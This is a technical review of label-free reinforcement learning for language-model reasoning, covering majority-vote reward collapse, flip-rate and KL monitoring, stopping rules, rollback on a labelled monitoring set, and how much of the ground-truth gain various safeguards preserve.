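KL divergence jumped at the same time as the reward in Shafayat and colleagues' run, so it confirmed the collapse but gave no early warning. When they trained on the easiest third of the data, the divergence stayed only slightly above its level in ground-truth training. A threshold from one program may not apply in another, because Shafayat and colleagues average the divergence over tokens, while He and colleagues define it for whole responses, which can make the value hundreds of times larger for the same change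 in the model.

The most direct test for a constant answer is to take the model's majority answer to each of a few hundred questions and calculate the fraction that match the most common one. By step 1,200, Shafayat and colleagues' model gave 1 as the answer to every prompt, so this fraction would have been 100%. If a shared shift grows gradually, as in Ding's theory, the fraction should start to rise before accuracy collapses, though how early it rises in a language model is an open question. The fraction is also better than a count of distinct answers for multiple-choice questions, where the count can't exceed the number of options.

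### When majority answers stop changing

*Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Lin, Kuai and colleagues, 2026) tracks individual questions while three models are trained with TTRL. Its flip rate is the fraction of questions whose majority answer changes from one step to the next. For a single question, it uses the fraction of the last five steps at which the majority answer changed. Each batch contains eight questions, so each of the 500 questions in MATH-500 comes up about once every 62 steps, and five votes on the same question presumably span five passes through the data.

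The flip rate usually peaked early, while the votes were still close, and fell as the model settled on its answers. Pass@1 did not visibly drop until after that. Lin and colleagues do not report how many steps earlier the flip rate changed, so their results show the order of events but not how much warning the flip rate gives.

The "Correct-Answer Extinction Window" is the early period in which correct answers can still win. It lasted for about the first third of training on MATH-500, or about 10 of 30 passes, and ended sooner on the harder AIME problems. For Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on MATH-500, 41.1% of the sampled answers were correct while the flip rate was high, but only 3.3% were correct after it had fallen. On the questions the model ended up getting wrong, the correct answer won about 58% of the votes at the start and almost none in the final third of training.

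The flip rate also falls when votes settle on correct answers, so a fall can show that the window is closing but not whether the winning answers are correct. It also does not flag a question on which the same wrong answer has led from the start.

Hwang, Park and colleagues (2026) provide independent evidence in *The Race Is Decided Early!* that the outcome is settled early. They trained three models on multiple-choice questions and counted a question as decided once one answer reached a probability of 95%. In the sets trained for 300 steps, no other answer later overtook the winner on any of the 1,792 decided questions. In simulations of a close race, the last change of leader usually came long before the question was decided, so a vote share of 95% is a late signal.

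They also derive how likely the second most common answer is to win. If every answer has its own adjustable score and two answers lead, this probability is approximately

$$\Pr(\text{runner-up wins}) \approx \Phi^{c}\!\left(\frac{\zeta_0}{\bar\sigma\sqrt{\eta}}\right).$$

Here $\zeta_0$ is the initial gap between the two answers' logits, $\eta$ is the effective step size, and $\bar\sigma$ measures the accumulated noise of the votes. $\Phi^c(x)$ is the chance that a standard normal variable exceeds $x$. If the fraction equals 1, the runner-up wins 16% of the time, and if it equals 2, about 2%. Smaller steps make the initial leader more likely to win, whether it is right or wrong. In a real network, shared parameters change these odds, because updates to the less common answers can favour one of the two leading answers.

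A settled vote may still change during training on a large dataset, as it did when the answer 0 took over in Rahman and colleagues' run. Such a takeover should make the flip rate rise a second time, late in training. This rise is a different warning from the early peak because many of the new majority answers should be the same.

### How many questions got worse

Lin and colleagues sort questions by their average accuracy at the first three checkpoints and at the last five. The table defines each category and gives the results for TTRL on MATH-500. The "marginal stable" shares were calculated by subtracting the other categories from the total.

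| Category | Initial accuracy | Final accuracy | Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable always right | At least 0.7 | At least 0.6 | 2.8% | 63.0% |
| Degraded | At least 0.5 | More than 0.2 lower | 53.8% | 13.8% |
| Marginal degraded | 0.15 to 0.7 | More than 0.15 lower | 6.4% | 2.0% |
| Marginal stable | 0.15 to 0.7 | At most 0.15 lower, or higher | 0.4% | 0.4% |
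| Learned | Below 0.15 | At least 0.5 | 0.2% | 0.6% |
| Always wrong | Below 0.15 | Below 0.5 | 36.4% | 20.2% |

Across three models and two question sets, MATH-500 and AIME 2025, Lin and colleagues report that 44.5% of questions were stable, 21.6% degraded and 0.7% were learned. They conclude that training harmed 31 questions for every one the models learned.

That ratio exaggerates the imbalance because learning is defined more strictly than degradation. A fall from 0.75 to 0.50 counts as degradation, but a rise from 0.20 to 1.00 counts only as "marginal stable". The categories also overlap, although Lin and colleagues call them mutually exclusive. For example, a question that falls from 0.90 to 0.65 is both "stable always right" and "degraded". Other questions fit no category, such as one that falls from 0.75 to 0.58.

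The average also hides large differences between models. Judging by the percentages, about four fifths of the degraded questions come from Llama on MATH-500. Qwen3-4B degraded on only 0.8% of the MATH-500 questions and learned 0.4%.

Llama's losses on degraded questions are hard to reconcile with its reported scores. Those questions lost 0.63 in accuracy on average, so the model's final accuracy could be at most about 45%, even if every category had the highest values its definition allows. But Lin and colleagues report that pass@1 rose from 43.9% before training to 52.1% after TTRL. The 52.1% may come from an earlier checkpoint. In any case, the figures don't support their claim that average accuracy hides damage on this scale, and a labelled monitoring set should have revealed the damage.

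### Intervening before the votes settle

Lin and colleagues use the flip rate to adjust training instead of stopping it. Their method, TTRL-Guard, has three parts:

1. It multiplies a question's loss by 1 minus half its flip rate. It reduces the loss further if one answer dominates despite frequent flips, or if an answer has dominated from the start without competition.
2. While a question's flip rate is above 0.3, it also gives a small reward to minority answers with at least eight rollouts.
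3. If a question's flip rate once exceeded 0.3 but its average vote share is now above 0.5, it skips the question with a probability of 0.7. It skips at most a quarter of the questions at any step.

The abstract describes the first part as weakening updates when the flip rate declines, but the formula weakens them when the flip rate is high. The factor should multiply the loss rather than the rewards, because GRPO divides a question's rewards by their standard deviation, which cancels any factor they share. The third part applies equally to contested questions that have settled on the correct answer, because the rule does not depend on correctness.

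Compared with TTRL, the method raised average pass@1 on four mathematics sets from 24.1% to 29.2% for Llama, from 42.3% to 45.5% for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and from 57.6% to 59.7% for Qwen3-4B. The largest relative gain, 54% for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on AIME 2025, amounts to two or three of 30 problems. On MATH-500, the share of Llama's questions in the two degraded categories fell from 60.2% to 28.0%. The method slowed Llama's training by 3.8% but made each step for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct 29.3% faster, because skipped questions need no update.

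Lin and colleagues regard the timing of the gains as causal evidence that controlling the flips prevents the damage. On AMC, however, their method leads by 1.4 points with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, or about one of 83 questions. They recommend the method for models that initially answer 30% to 70% of the questions correctly, because correct answers are too rare to protect below that range and few questions are contested above it.

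### Stopping rules and their thresholds

A recent review, *Stopping Rules for Monte Carlo Methods* (2025), finds that practitioners of reinforcement learning mostly stop by rules of thumb, such as a fixed budget or a moving average of performance. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Updating Stops Being Learning*, propose a more principled rule for systems like R-Zero, which generate their own questions in rounds. After each round, they train a small language model on the questions and answers of that round. They then measure how much harder the next round's text is for this small model to predict:

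$$C_t = \bar\ell(D_t) - \bar\ell(D_{t-1}),$$

where $D_t$ is the text of round $t$ and $\bar\ell$ is the average negative log-probability per token under the model trained on round $t-1$. They call $C_t$ the learnable information gain and stop when it stays below a tenth of its first value for two rounds in a row.

When Wang and colleagues ran R-Zero for 15 rounds with Qwen3-4B-Base, $C_t$ reached zero in round 3, accuracy peaked in round 4, and the decline began in round 9. Entropy, reward variance and two measures of textual variety did not predict the decline. The rule would have stopped the run near its peak accuracy. They report the same pattern for five other methods.

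The signal measures novelty, not correctness, so a round full of new mistakes would also score highly. If the small model fits the previous round perfectly, $C_t$ equals the KL divergence between the two rounds plus the change in entropy. It can therefore be zero while the text is still changing, if a drop in entropy offsets the KL divergence. The rule also depends on newly generated questions. With a fixed question set, only the responses can provide new text, and Wang and colleagues' main experiment does not test that case.

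Absolute thresholds rarely carry over between models or datasets. In the Model Collapse Step test, seven models with the same settings failed after 14 to 195 steps, and Shafayat and colleagues' model lasted much longer on an easier dataset than on DAPO. R-Zero, run on the same base model, peaked after three rounds for Huang and colleagues and after four for Wang and colleagues. Lin and colleagues warn that their own settings need tuning for each dataset. A relative threshold, such as a tenth of the signal's first value, at least adjusts to the signal's scale.

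### A small labelled monitoring set

Deciding when to stop is much easier with known answers to a few hundred questions. Shafayat and colleagues held out 1% of DAPO, about 174 questions, and stopped training when accuracy on them peaked. At that step, the model's accuracy on three competition sets was also close to its best. DAPO and the competition sets are all mathematical, so the result does not show that questions in one subject can be used to monitor training in another. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, a collapse that was obvious on GSM8K was hardly visible on a code-reasoning test. The monitoring questions should therefore have the same subject and answer format as the training questions.

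With one response to each of $n$ questions and a true accuracy of $p$, the standard error of the measured accuracy is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}},$$

or about 3.5 points for 200 questions at 50%. A 10-point fall is then visible, but a 3-point fall is not.

Using the same questions at every check makes the comparison more precise, because only questions whose result changes contribute noise. Suppose that, out of 200 answers, 30 turn from right to wrong and 10 from wrong to right. Accuracy falls by 10 points, with a standard error of about 3.1. If instead 13 turn wrong and 7 turn right, accuracy falls by 3 points with a standard error of 2.2, which could easily be chance. If a tenth of the results change between checks, detecting a 3-point fall at two standard errors takes about 450 questions.

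Repeated checks also make a false alarm more likely. If each check has a 2.3% chance of a false alarm, 20 independent checks have a 37% chance of at least one. Sampling fresh responses before stopping removes some false alarms.

If the program saves checkpoints and the labelled questions are sufficient to identify a good one, a late alarm only wastes computing time. Early signals such as the flip rate matter more for methods that change the training while it can still favor correct answers.

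### Monitoring and rollback on a sample log

The following procedure combines both kinds of signal. Its thresholds are rough suggestions that nobody has tested.

1. Draw 200 questions at random from the training pool, establish their answers and keep them out of training.
2. Every 50 steps, save a checkpoint, sample eight responses to each question, and record the accuracy and the label-free signals. If training uses 64 questions and eight rollouts per step, this adds about 6% to the number of responses.
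3. Pause and read responses if one majority answer covers more than twice as many questions as the most common true answer, or if the flip rate rises again after falling.
4. Stop if unrelated questions are acquiring the same answer. Also stop if accuracy is 7 points below its peak at two checks in a row, or 10 points below at one check and again with fresh responses.
5. Return to a checkpoint from before the first warning, and change the reward or the data before resuming.

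In the invented log below, the flip rate is the fraction of the 200 questions whose majority answer has changed since the previous check. The most common correct answer applies to 3% of the questions.

| Step | Vote share | Flip rate | Questions sharing one majority answer | KL per token | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.52 | – | 3% | 0 | 45.1% |
| 100 | 0.63 | 0.24 | 3% | 0.02 | 51.6% |
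| 200 | 0.72 | 0.15 | 3% | 0.04 | 56.2% |
| 300 | 0.78 | 0.09 | 4% | 0.06 | 57.4% |
| 400 | 0.82 | 0.07 | 5% | 0.08 | 55.8% |
| 450 | 0.85 | 0.13 | 9% | 0.13 | 52.1% |
| 500 | 0.93 | 0.31 | 27% | 0.45 | 38.3% |

At step 400, accuracy is 1.6 points below its peak, too little to act on. At step 450 it is 5.3 points below, still short of the limit, but both label-free warnings have appeared. One answer now wins the vote on 18 questions and can be right on at most six of them. If the responses to the other 12 show sound working followed by that same answer, the run should stop at step 450. Judged by accuracy alone, it would have continued until step 500.

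The checkpoints from steps 200, 300 and 400 are too close in accuracy to rank with 200 questions. Step 300 is the natural choice for immediate use, but step 200 is probably better for further training with a different safeguard, since its lower vote share leaves more alternatives to the majority answers. Resuming from either with the same reward and questions would probably end in another collapse, because a new random seed mainly changes the outcome of votes that are nearly tied.

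## Measuring how much of the gain a safeguard preserves

Rolling back a run recovers the best accuracy it reached, but known answers might have taken the model further. To measure the difference, let $B$ be the untrained model's score, $M$ its score after training with a safeguard, and $G$ its score after ground-truth training. The preserved share is

$$S = \frac{M-B}{G-B}.$$

A share of 100% means the safeguard did as well as ground-truth training, 0% means no improvement, and a negative share means training made the model worse.

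The share of the gain preserved can be very different at the best checkpoint and at the end of training. When Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base on DAPO-14k with plain majority voting, its average over four mathematics benchmarks rose from 30.8% to 46.9%, then collapsed to 2.3%. Training on ground-truth labels reached 60.6%. Majority voting therefore preserved 54% of the ground-truth gain at its best checkpoint and −95% at the end.

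The preserved share also differs from the fraction of peak accuracy that a model retains, which Joarder and colleagues report for KL-Cov. A model that rises from 60% to 75% and falls back to 66.7% retains 89% of its peak accuracy but only 45% of its gain.

### How the share varies between benchmarks

The next table gives the shares for Qwen3-8B-Base trained on MATH. Version I of Co-rewarding swaps labels between two wordings of a question, and version II takes the labels from a slowly updated teacher model.

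| Benchmark | Gain from true answers (points) | Majority voting | Version I | Version II |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 10.2 | 73% | 86% | 82% |
| GSM8K | 59.4 | 104% | 111% | 109% |
| AMC | 33.3 | 85% | 91% | 98% |
| AIME 2024 | 13.4 | 90% | 85% | 80% |
| Average score | 29.1 | 94% | 100% | 100% |

Version I preserves a larger share of the gain than majority voting on MATH-500 and a smaller share on AIME 2024, but neither difference means much. The 14-point gap in share on MATH-500 comes from seven of 500 questions, and the gap on AIME 2024 comes from about a fifth of one problem.

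If each of the three scores has an independent standard error $s$, the standard error of the share is approximately

$$\frac{s}{G-B}\sqrt{1+S^2+(1-S)^2}.$$

For MATH-500, $s$ is about 1.8 points, which gives version I's share a standard error of about 23 percentage points. The true error is smaller because all three models answer the same questions, but the share is still imprecise because its denominator is a gain of only 10 points.

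The last row averages the shares above it, weighted by each benchmark's gain from true answers, so GSM8K counts for 51% and MATH-500 for 9%. Without GSM8K, majority voting preserves 84% of the gain and version I preserves 89%.

### Shares for the published safeguards

When a safeguard uses some known answers, the share of the gain it preserves reflects both those answers and the pseudo-labels. In Yang and colleagues' experiments, majority voting on 45,000 unlabelled questions preserved 72% of the gain from training with labels on all 45,000. Training on 1,000 labelled questions alone preserved 77%, and TraPO, which added selected majority votes on 3,000 more questions, preserved 89%.

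Using the score with 1,000 labels as the starting point and the score with 4,000 labels as the target isolates the contribution of the votes. TraPO then preserves $(42.6-39.4)/(43.1-39.4) = 86\%$ of the gain from 3,000 more labels. Plain mixing with majority voting preserves −5%, meaning that it scores below the starting point.

The table below covers safeguards with published scores for all three quantities. Each share is calculated from that study's average score on mathematics or mixed benchmarks, except for the schedule, which uses only MATH-500, and CARE, which uses logic puzzles.

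| Safeguard | Model | Gain from true answers (points) | Majority voting | Safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy-to-hard schedule | Qwen2.5-0.5B | 10.4 | −225% | 90% |
| RESTRAIN | Qwen3-4B-Base | 13.4 | 31% | 97% |
| RESTRAIN | OctoThinker Hybrid-8B-Base | 25.4 | 65% | 85% |
| Dual Consensus | Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 4.2 | 12% | 98% |
| Dual Consensus | Qwen3-4B-Base | 7.8 | 82% | 95% |
| Dual Consensus | Qwen3-8B-Base | 8.6 | 62% | 70% |
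| Co-rewarding-I, DAPO-14k | Qwen3-8B-Base | 33.8 | 79% | 77% |
| Co-rewarding-II, DAPO-14k | Qwen3-8B-Base | 33.8 | 79% | 89% |
| Co-rewarding-II, DAPO-14k | Qwen3-4B-Base | 29.8 | 54% | 92% |
| JURY-RL | Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 11.5 | 67% | 103% |
| JURY-RL | Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 4.4 | 86% | 118% |
| JURY-RL | Qwen2.5-7B | 18.7 | 72% | 92% |
| TraPO, 1,000 labels | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 26.5 | 72% | 89% |
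| CARE, 20% of each batch labelled | Qwen3-8B-Base | 80.3 | −4% | 98% |

The two shares in each row can be compared only with each other. Three studies trained Qwen3-4B-Base with plain majority voting on nearly the same DAPO questions, and the preserved shares were 31%, 54% and 82%. This spread comes from differences in settings, benchmarks and checkpoints, and it is larger than most of the differences between safeguards.

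For RESTRAIN on Qwen3-4B-Base, the share drops from 97% to 80% if only the four mathematics benchmarks count.

### What distorts the share

The share of the gain that a method appears to preserve depends on the starting score, which varies between papers. For untrained Qwen3-4B-Base on MATH-500, Bai and colleagues report 61.5%, Yu and colleagues 68.0% and Zhang and colleagues 71.2%, presumably because their prompts, sampling or answer extraction differ. In the experiments of Yu and colleagues, TTRL reached 76.3% and ground-truth training 85.0%, so TTRL achieved 49% of the gain from ground-truth training. That share would be 63% with the starting score from Bai and colleagues and 37% with the one from Zhang and colleagues.

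Part of the gain may come from learning to present answers as the grading program expects. In the tests by Yang and colleagues, Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 11.1% on GPQA before training, although guessing among four options would give 25%. Training with majority voting raised the score to 35.4%, and training with true answers raised it to 40.4%, so majority voting preserved 83% of the gain from true answers. If the gains are measured from 25% instead, the share is 68%. Any gain that every method achieves equally raises the share when it is below 100%.

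A weak comparison run can make a safeguard appear to preserve more of the gain. Training Qwen3-8B-Base with true answers brought it to 82.6% on MATH-500 when the questions came from MATH, and to 86.6% when they came from DAPO-14k. Version I, trained on MATH, preserved 86% of the gain from the first run, but this would be only 62% of the gain from the second.

Yu and colleagues call ground-truth training an empirical upper bound, but one of their experiments exceeds it. A model trained on 5,000 synthetic questions, with labels written by another Qwen model, averaged 53.0%, compared with 51.4% for one trained on DAPO questions with true answers. Most of the difference comes from multiple-choice questions. On MMLU-STEM, the model trained on synthetic questions scored 83.6% and the one trained on DAPO scored 73.7%. RESTRAIN scored 80.9%, which is 147% of the gain from training on DAPO with true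 answers, but 89% of the gain from training on the synthetic questions.

The share doesn't measure preserved gain when ground-truth training lowers a score. Qwen2.5-7B's MMLU-Pro score fell from 44.8% to 41.1% after training on true MATH answers, and from 44.8% to 37.5% with version II. The formula gives version II a share of 201%, although version II lost twice as many points as ground-truth training.

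Using test answers to select the best checkpoint gives a label-free method information that its user wouldn't have. It also favours checkpoints that scored well by luck. If ten equally good checkpoints have independent errors of 1 point, the highest score will be about 1.5 points too high on average, which adds 15 percentage points to the share on MATH-500 in the first table. Zhang and colleagues monitored their runs with the 5,000 MATH test problems, which include the 500 in MATH-500, so any checkpoint chosen using those results would partly depend on the answers to a reported benchmark.

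The share of the gain that a method preserves depends on the length of the run. In the main comparison by He and colleagues, majority voting's share was about 100% early on and fell as the run continued. A safeguard whose accuracy merely holds steady will also have a smaller share in a longer run, as long as ground-truth training keeps improving.

**Pass@1 without pass@k.** A method can preserve most of the gain in pass@1 while losing alternative answers. When Zhang and colleagues trained two Qwen models on the AMC questions, version I had the highest average accuracy, followed by majority voting and then version II. For pass@64, the order was exactly reversed on both models:

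| Model | Measure | Untrained | Version I | Majority voting | Version II |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Average accuracy | 17.3% | 45.8% | 44.4% | 41.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Pass@64 | 75.9% | 73.5% | 85.5% | 88.0% |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | Average accuracy | 21.0% | 53.6% | 51.4% | 49.3% |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | Pass@64 | 86.8% | 84.3% | 85.5% | 91.6% |

A preserved share for pass@k would show such losses, but it requires pass@k from the ground-truth run as well.

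### Gains from random rewards

A high share may also reflect the model more than the reward. In *Spurious Rewards* (2025), Qwen2.5-Math-7B gained 29.1 points on MATH-500 with rewards based on true answers, 27.1 with majority voting and 21.4 with random rewards. Random rewards preserved about three quarters of the gain without any information about the answers, but they often failed to help Llama and OLMo models. The paper attributes the gain from random rewards to GRPO's clipping, which can reinforce habits the model already has, such as reasoning in code.

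*Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) offers another explanation, which is that many of the benchmark problems were in Qwen2.5's pretraining data. On newly generated arithmetic problems, only accurate rewards steadily improved the model beyond what it could do before reinforcement learning. Both explanations could be true, since clipping could make the model produce memorized solutions more often. Under either one, a Qwen2.5 model's score on MATH-500 is poor evidence that it learned anything from pseudo-labels.

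A run with random rewards is a useful control. If $R$ is its score, then $(M-R)/(G-R)$ measures how much of the gain beyond random rewards a method preserves. In *Spurious Rewards*, this correction lowers majority voting's share from 93% to 74%. The control would be most informative for TraPO, whose main results use the same model as *Spurious Rewards*. The shares for Llama models are less prone to this problem, but these models' gains from true answers are often so small that the shares are very noisy.

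### Is collapse inevitable?

He and colleagues conclude that collapse under intrinsic rewards is "not an engineering problem but a fundamental limitation". Several papers on safeguards nevertheless report stable runs. The two sides have mostly tested different things:

| Study | Rewards | Longest runs on large datasets | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| He and colleagues | Five plain intrinsic rewards | Qwen3-1.7B-Base, about 1,000 steps or four passes through DAPO-17k | Collapse even with the most stable settings |
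| Zhang and colleagues | Swapped labels, moving teacher | Qwen and Llama models, up to 330 steps or three passes through DAPO-14k | Swapped labels collapsed, the moving teacher did not |
| Yu and colleagues | RESTRAIN | Qwen3-4B-Base, more than 1,500 steps on DAPO-14k | Accuracy still improving |

He and colleagues include label swapping in their survey of intrinsic rewards, but it is not one of the five rewards they compare in training. Their formula adds a reward for agreeing with the majority on the original wording to one for agreeing with the majority on the rewrite, whereas Co-rewarding-I uses only the majority from the other wording. Their convergence theorem covers votes by the current policy, so it does not directly apply to a separate teacher.

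The stable runs with a moving teacher are weak evidence against the claim that collapse is inevitable, because they covered about 42,000 question presentations and the extended run by He and colleagues collapsed only after about 68,000. The most useful overlap between the experiments would have been Qwen3-1.7B-Base trained on DAPO, but Zhang and colleagues trained that model on MATH and not on DAPO.

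RESTRAIN is a stronger counterexample because it remained stable at least 30 times as long as TTRL, which collapsed after 50 steps in the same setup. But this result comes from one model and a narrow choice of settings. Most other safeguards provide little evidence in this dispute. TraPO and CARE use known answers, and JURY-RL uses an external verifier, so none of them relies on intrinsic rewards alone. Many other stable runs used small test sets, on which He and colleagues also found no collapse.

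The disagreement is partly about what collapse means, since the theorem predicts that a model's answers will settle but not that its accuracy will fall to zero. The distilled Qwen model tested by He and colleagues also stayed stable on a large dataset. Their evidence supports the narrower claim that plain intrinsic rewards usually fail in long training on large, difficult datasets when many of the model's preferred answers are wrong.

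A direct test would be to train Qwen3-1.7B-Base on DAPO-17k with each safeguard for at least 12 passes, three times as long as the best plain run lasted, and to repeat each run with several random seeds. No finite run can rule out a later collapse, but someone training a model would only need to know that accuracy levels off well before any collapse begins.

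## Whether label-free rewards can teach what the model cannot judge

A model can train for thousands of steps without collapsing and still only repeat its original answers more consistently. Under a majority-vote reward, the model judges a question correctly if the right answer is its most common one. Whether training can also help on the other questions depends on why the right answer isn't the most common.

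### Outvoted, missing and uncheckable answers

| Case | Where the correct answer is | What a safeguard would have to supply |
|---|---|---|
| Outvoted | Among the samples, behind a more common wrong answer | Evidence that favours it over the winner |
| Missing | Almost never among the samples | A correct solution, or easier steps towards one |
| Uncheckable | Unknown, because no person can tell right from wrong | Evidence that doesn't depend on human judgement, and a way to tell whether training worked |

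*Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* gives a rough idea of how common the first two cases are. After ten steps of majority-vote training on other questions, Qwen3-4B-Base answered each of the 134 hardest MATH-500 problems 64 times. The correct answer won the vote on 54% of the problems, appeared but lost on about 32%, and never appeared on about 14%.

These two cases differ in degree. In the running example, the wrong answer has a probability of 0.40 and the correct one 0.35, so the correct answer becomes the more likely of the two once training raises its odds against the wrong one by a factor of 1.14. If the probabilities are 0.60 and 0.01, the factor is 60. On the logarithmic scale a model uses to compute probabilities, the second change is about 30 times as large as the first.

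When a model rarely produces a correct response, even a perfect grader has little to reward. If one response in 1,000 is correct, fewer than 1% of groups of eight responses contain a correct one. Rahman and colleagues left their smaller models out of the graph puzzles because none of 16 attempts at a puzzle succeeded. Training on worked solutions or easier versions of the question can make correct responses common enough to reward.

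Votes alone rarely seem to teach a model to answer questions it almost always gets wrong. In the TTRL runs by Lin and colleagues, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct each learned fewer than 3% of such questions in MATH-500. Lin and colleagues did not compare these runs with training on true answers, so some of the questions may have been too hard for any reward.

In the third case, people cannot check the answer to a question. The correct answer may be the model's most common one, a less common one, or missing from its samples, and nobody can tell which.

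### Training on single questions and wrong majorities

The most direct test of whether training corrects a model's errors comes from He and colleagues. In 22 of their 25 runs on single questions, rewarding certainty did not change whether the greedy answer, produced by picking the most probable token at every step, was correct. In the other three runs, two answers went from wrong to right and one went from right to wrong.

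None of the three runs shows a model learning something it could not judge. In the two successful runs, the highest-reward response among the eight samples was usually correct, even while the greedy answer was wrong. The model's certainty already favoured the right answer, and training changed the greedy answer to match. In the failed run, the highest-reward response switched between right and wrong.

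In the next experiment, He and colleagues chose six questions on which the highest-reward response was mostly wrong and trained a separate copy of the model on each. The greedy answers to two questions outside the training set still changed from wrong to right. However, training had also corrected the answers to these two questions in the first experiment, so the model was already close to solving them. The result shows that answers to other questions can improve while training reinforces a wrong one, but two test questions this easy to correct cannot show how often that happens.

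The third experiment used 32 DAPO questions. He and colleagues sampled 64 responses to each question in advance and kept only questions whose most common answer was wrong and made up more than 40% of the responses. Training used votes among eight rollouts, so one or two votes were correct at a few early steps, but none were correct after step 100. Accuracy on AIME 2024 and AMC 2023 still rose.

This gain cannot have come from learning correct answers to the 32 questions. It may have come from learning to finish a response in the expected format, since a rollout without a readable answer never matches the majority. He and colleagues cite an explanation that early gains come from learning output formats. They do not describe a control run with random rewards on the same questions, which would have helped to rule out format learning as the cause.

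### New ability or better use of existing ability

Training can raise a model's score on a subject without teaching it that subject. When Rahman and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on eight graph puzzles, using the true answers, its accuracy on MATH-500 rose by 21.0 points. The puzzles contain very little of the mathematics in MATH-500, so the model must already have had most of the ability.

He and colleagues nevertheless argue that TTRL adds ability, because single responses from the trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B score higher on AIME 2024 than the untrained model's majority vote over 1,024 responses. But a correct answer that lost that vote may still have appeared many times among the 1,024 responses. The comparison therefore shows that training can make the model give correct answers that were previously outvoted, but not whether it also produced correct answers that were absent from those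 responses.

Pass@k at large $k$ is a better test of whether training has added new ability. If the untrained model solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts on average, its pass@64 is 6% and its pass@1,024 is 64%. A gain at $k=64$ may therefore mean only that training made a rare correct answer more common, while a gain that persists at $k=1{,}024$ is stronger evidence of new ability. At very large $k$, however, guessing can also succeed. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so uniform guessing scores 64% at $k=1{,}024$, and someone has to check the working as well as the answer.

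The evidence at $k=64$ is mixed. In the test-time runs of Zhang and colleagues, majority voting raised pass@64 by almost ten points for one Qwen model and lowered it slightly for another. In *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, pass@64 on the hardest MATH-500 problems after ten steps was nearly the same whether the model trained with votes (86.2%) or true answers (85.5%). Majority accuracy was higher with true answers, at 59.0% compared with 54.1%, but that difference was within the spread between seeds.

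The evidence therefore better supports the view that label-free training helps a model use its existing ability than that it teaches new ability. The distinction matters less in practice than it may seem. A model that solves a problem once in a million attempts cannot solve it for any ordinary purpose, so training that makes the solution common would be valuable under either view.

### Why wrong votes can still improve a model

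Under the sharpening theorem, a question's majority answer takes over, but the theorem treats each question separately. In practice, the model uses the same parameters for every question. The hopeful argument is that if most votes are right, the skills they reinforce may also make correct answers more common on questions where the vote is wrong.

*Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* measured this effect. At batch sizes of 64 to 128, a question's own gradient accounted for less than 1% of the change in the model's output on that question. In the first training batch of Qwen3-4B-Base, the majority answer was wrong on 76 questions. To a first approximation, the update from voting still raised the expected true reward on 82% of them.

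Whether wrong votes misdirect an update depends on how their errors add up. Suppose that a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the $B$ questions in a batch have wrong votes. Let $s_e$ be the typical length of the error that such a vote adds at right angles to the true update, and $s_g$ the typical length of a question's true gradient. Let $\rho_e$ and $\rho_g$ measure how closely the errors and the true gradients of different questions align. The length $R$ of the misdirected part, relative to the true update, is then given by

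$$R^2 = \varepsilon\,\frac{s_e^2}{s_g^2}\cdot\frac{1+(\varepsilon B-1)\,\rho_e}{1+(B-1)\,\rho_g}.$$

If the errors have no common direction, $\rho_e$ is zero and $R$ shrinks as the batch grows. For example, if 30% of votes are wrong, the errors have the same length as the true gradients, and $\rho_g = 0.02$, then $R$ is 0.22 for 256 questions and 0.08 for 2,560. If the errors are instead as well aligned with one another as the true gradients are, $R$ is 0.35 for 256 questions and 0.31 for 2,560, and no batch size brings it below 0.30.

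In Qwen3-4B-Base, the errors of majority voting were hardly more aligned than those of a random reward. Their average alignment was 0.0004 or less, compared with 0.022 for true gradients on questions where the majority was right and 0.007 where it was wrong. The paper also describes experiments that deliberately flipped true rewards, either at random or for the longest correct and shortest incorrect responses. The table shows the estimated cosine between the resulting update and the true one for Qwen3-1.7B-Base. A value of 1 means the same direction, and values slightly above 1 result from sampling error.

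| Rewards flipped | At random | By the length rule |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.00 | 0.77 |
| 20% | 1.01 | 0.29 |
| 30% | 1.04 | −0.13 |

Majority voting also came out at 1.00, even with 7.5% of its rewards wrong. A model can thus tolerate many scattered errors, but shared errors at the same rate can move the update away from the correct answers.

The benefit extended to questions outside the training set. Before training, the model's majority answer was wrong on 66 of the 134 hardest MATH-500 problems. After 20 steps of training with majority-vote rewards, it was right on 13 of those 66, about three times as many as resampling alone would produce. It changed from right to wrong on about three of the other 68. These results are the best evidence so far that training on votes for some questions can correct the model's judgement on others, although 13 is a small count and the standard error on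 13 of 66 is about 5 percentage points.

The repair was much weaker than with true answers. On all of MATH-500, 20 steps of training with majority voting raised single-response accuracy by 23.7 points, compared with 26.2 for true answers. But it raised the accuracy of a vote among 64 responses, which is the better measure of what the model can judge, by only 2.6 points, compared with 9.9 for true answers.

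The gradient comparison also leaves out every question on which no rollout was correct. On those questions, rewards based on true answers produce no update, whereas voting usually reinforces a wrong answer, so the close agreement between the two updates does not extend to them. The agreement also does not guarantee a good outcome over many steps. Errors from successive steps added up slightly faster than errors with random signs would, and they have more opportunity to accumulate in test-time training, where a few questions repeat many times.

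### From easy questions to hard ones

When the vote is right, the vote reward equals the true reward. Label-free training on questions the model judges well is therefore the same as training with true answers on questions that are easy for the model. Researchers hope this also improves the model on hard questions, an effect called easy-to-hard generalization. In weak-to-strong generalization, a strong model learns from a weaker supervisor's labels and ideally surpasses that supervisor.

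Both ideas predate most label-free reinforcement learning of language models. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov et al., 2023) fine-tuned strong models on labels from weaker ones. The strong models usually did better than their supervisors, though not as well as when trained on true labels. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks* (Hase, Bansal et al., 2024) found that models trained on easy questions often did nearly as well on hard questions as models trained on hard ones.

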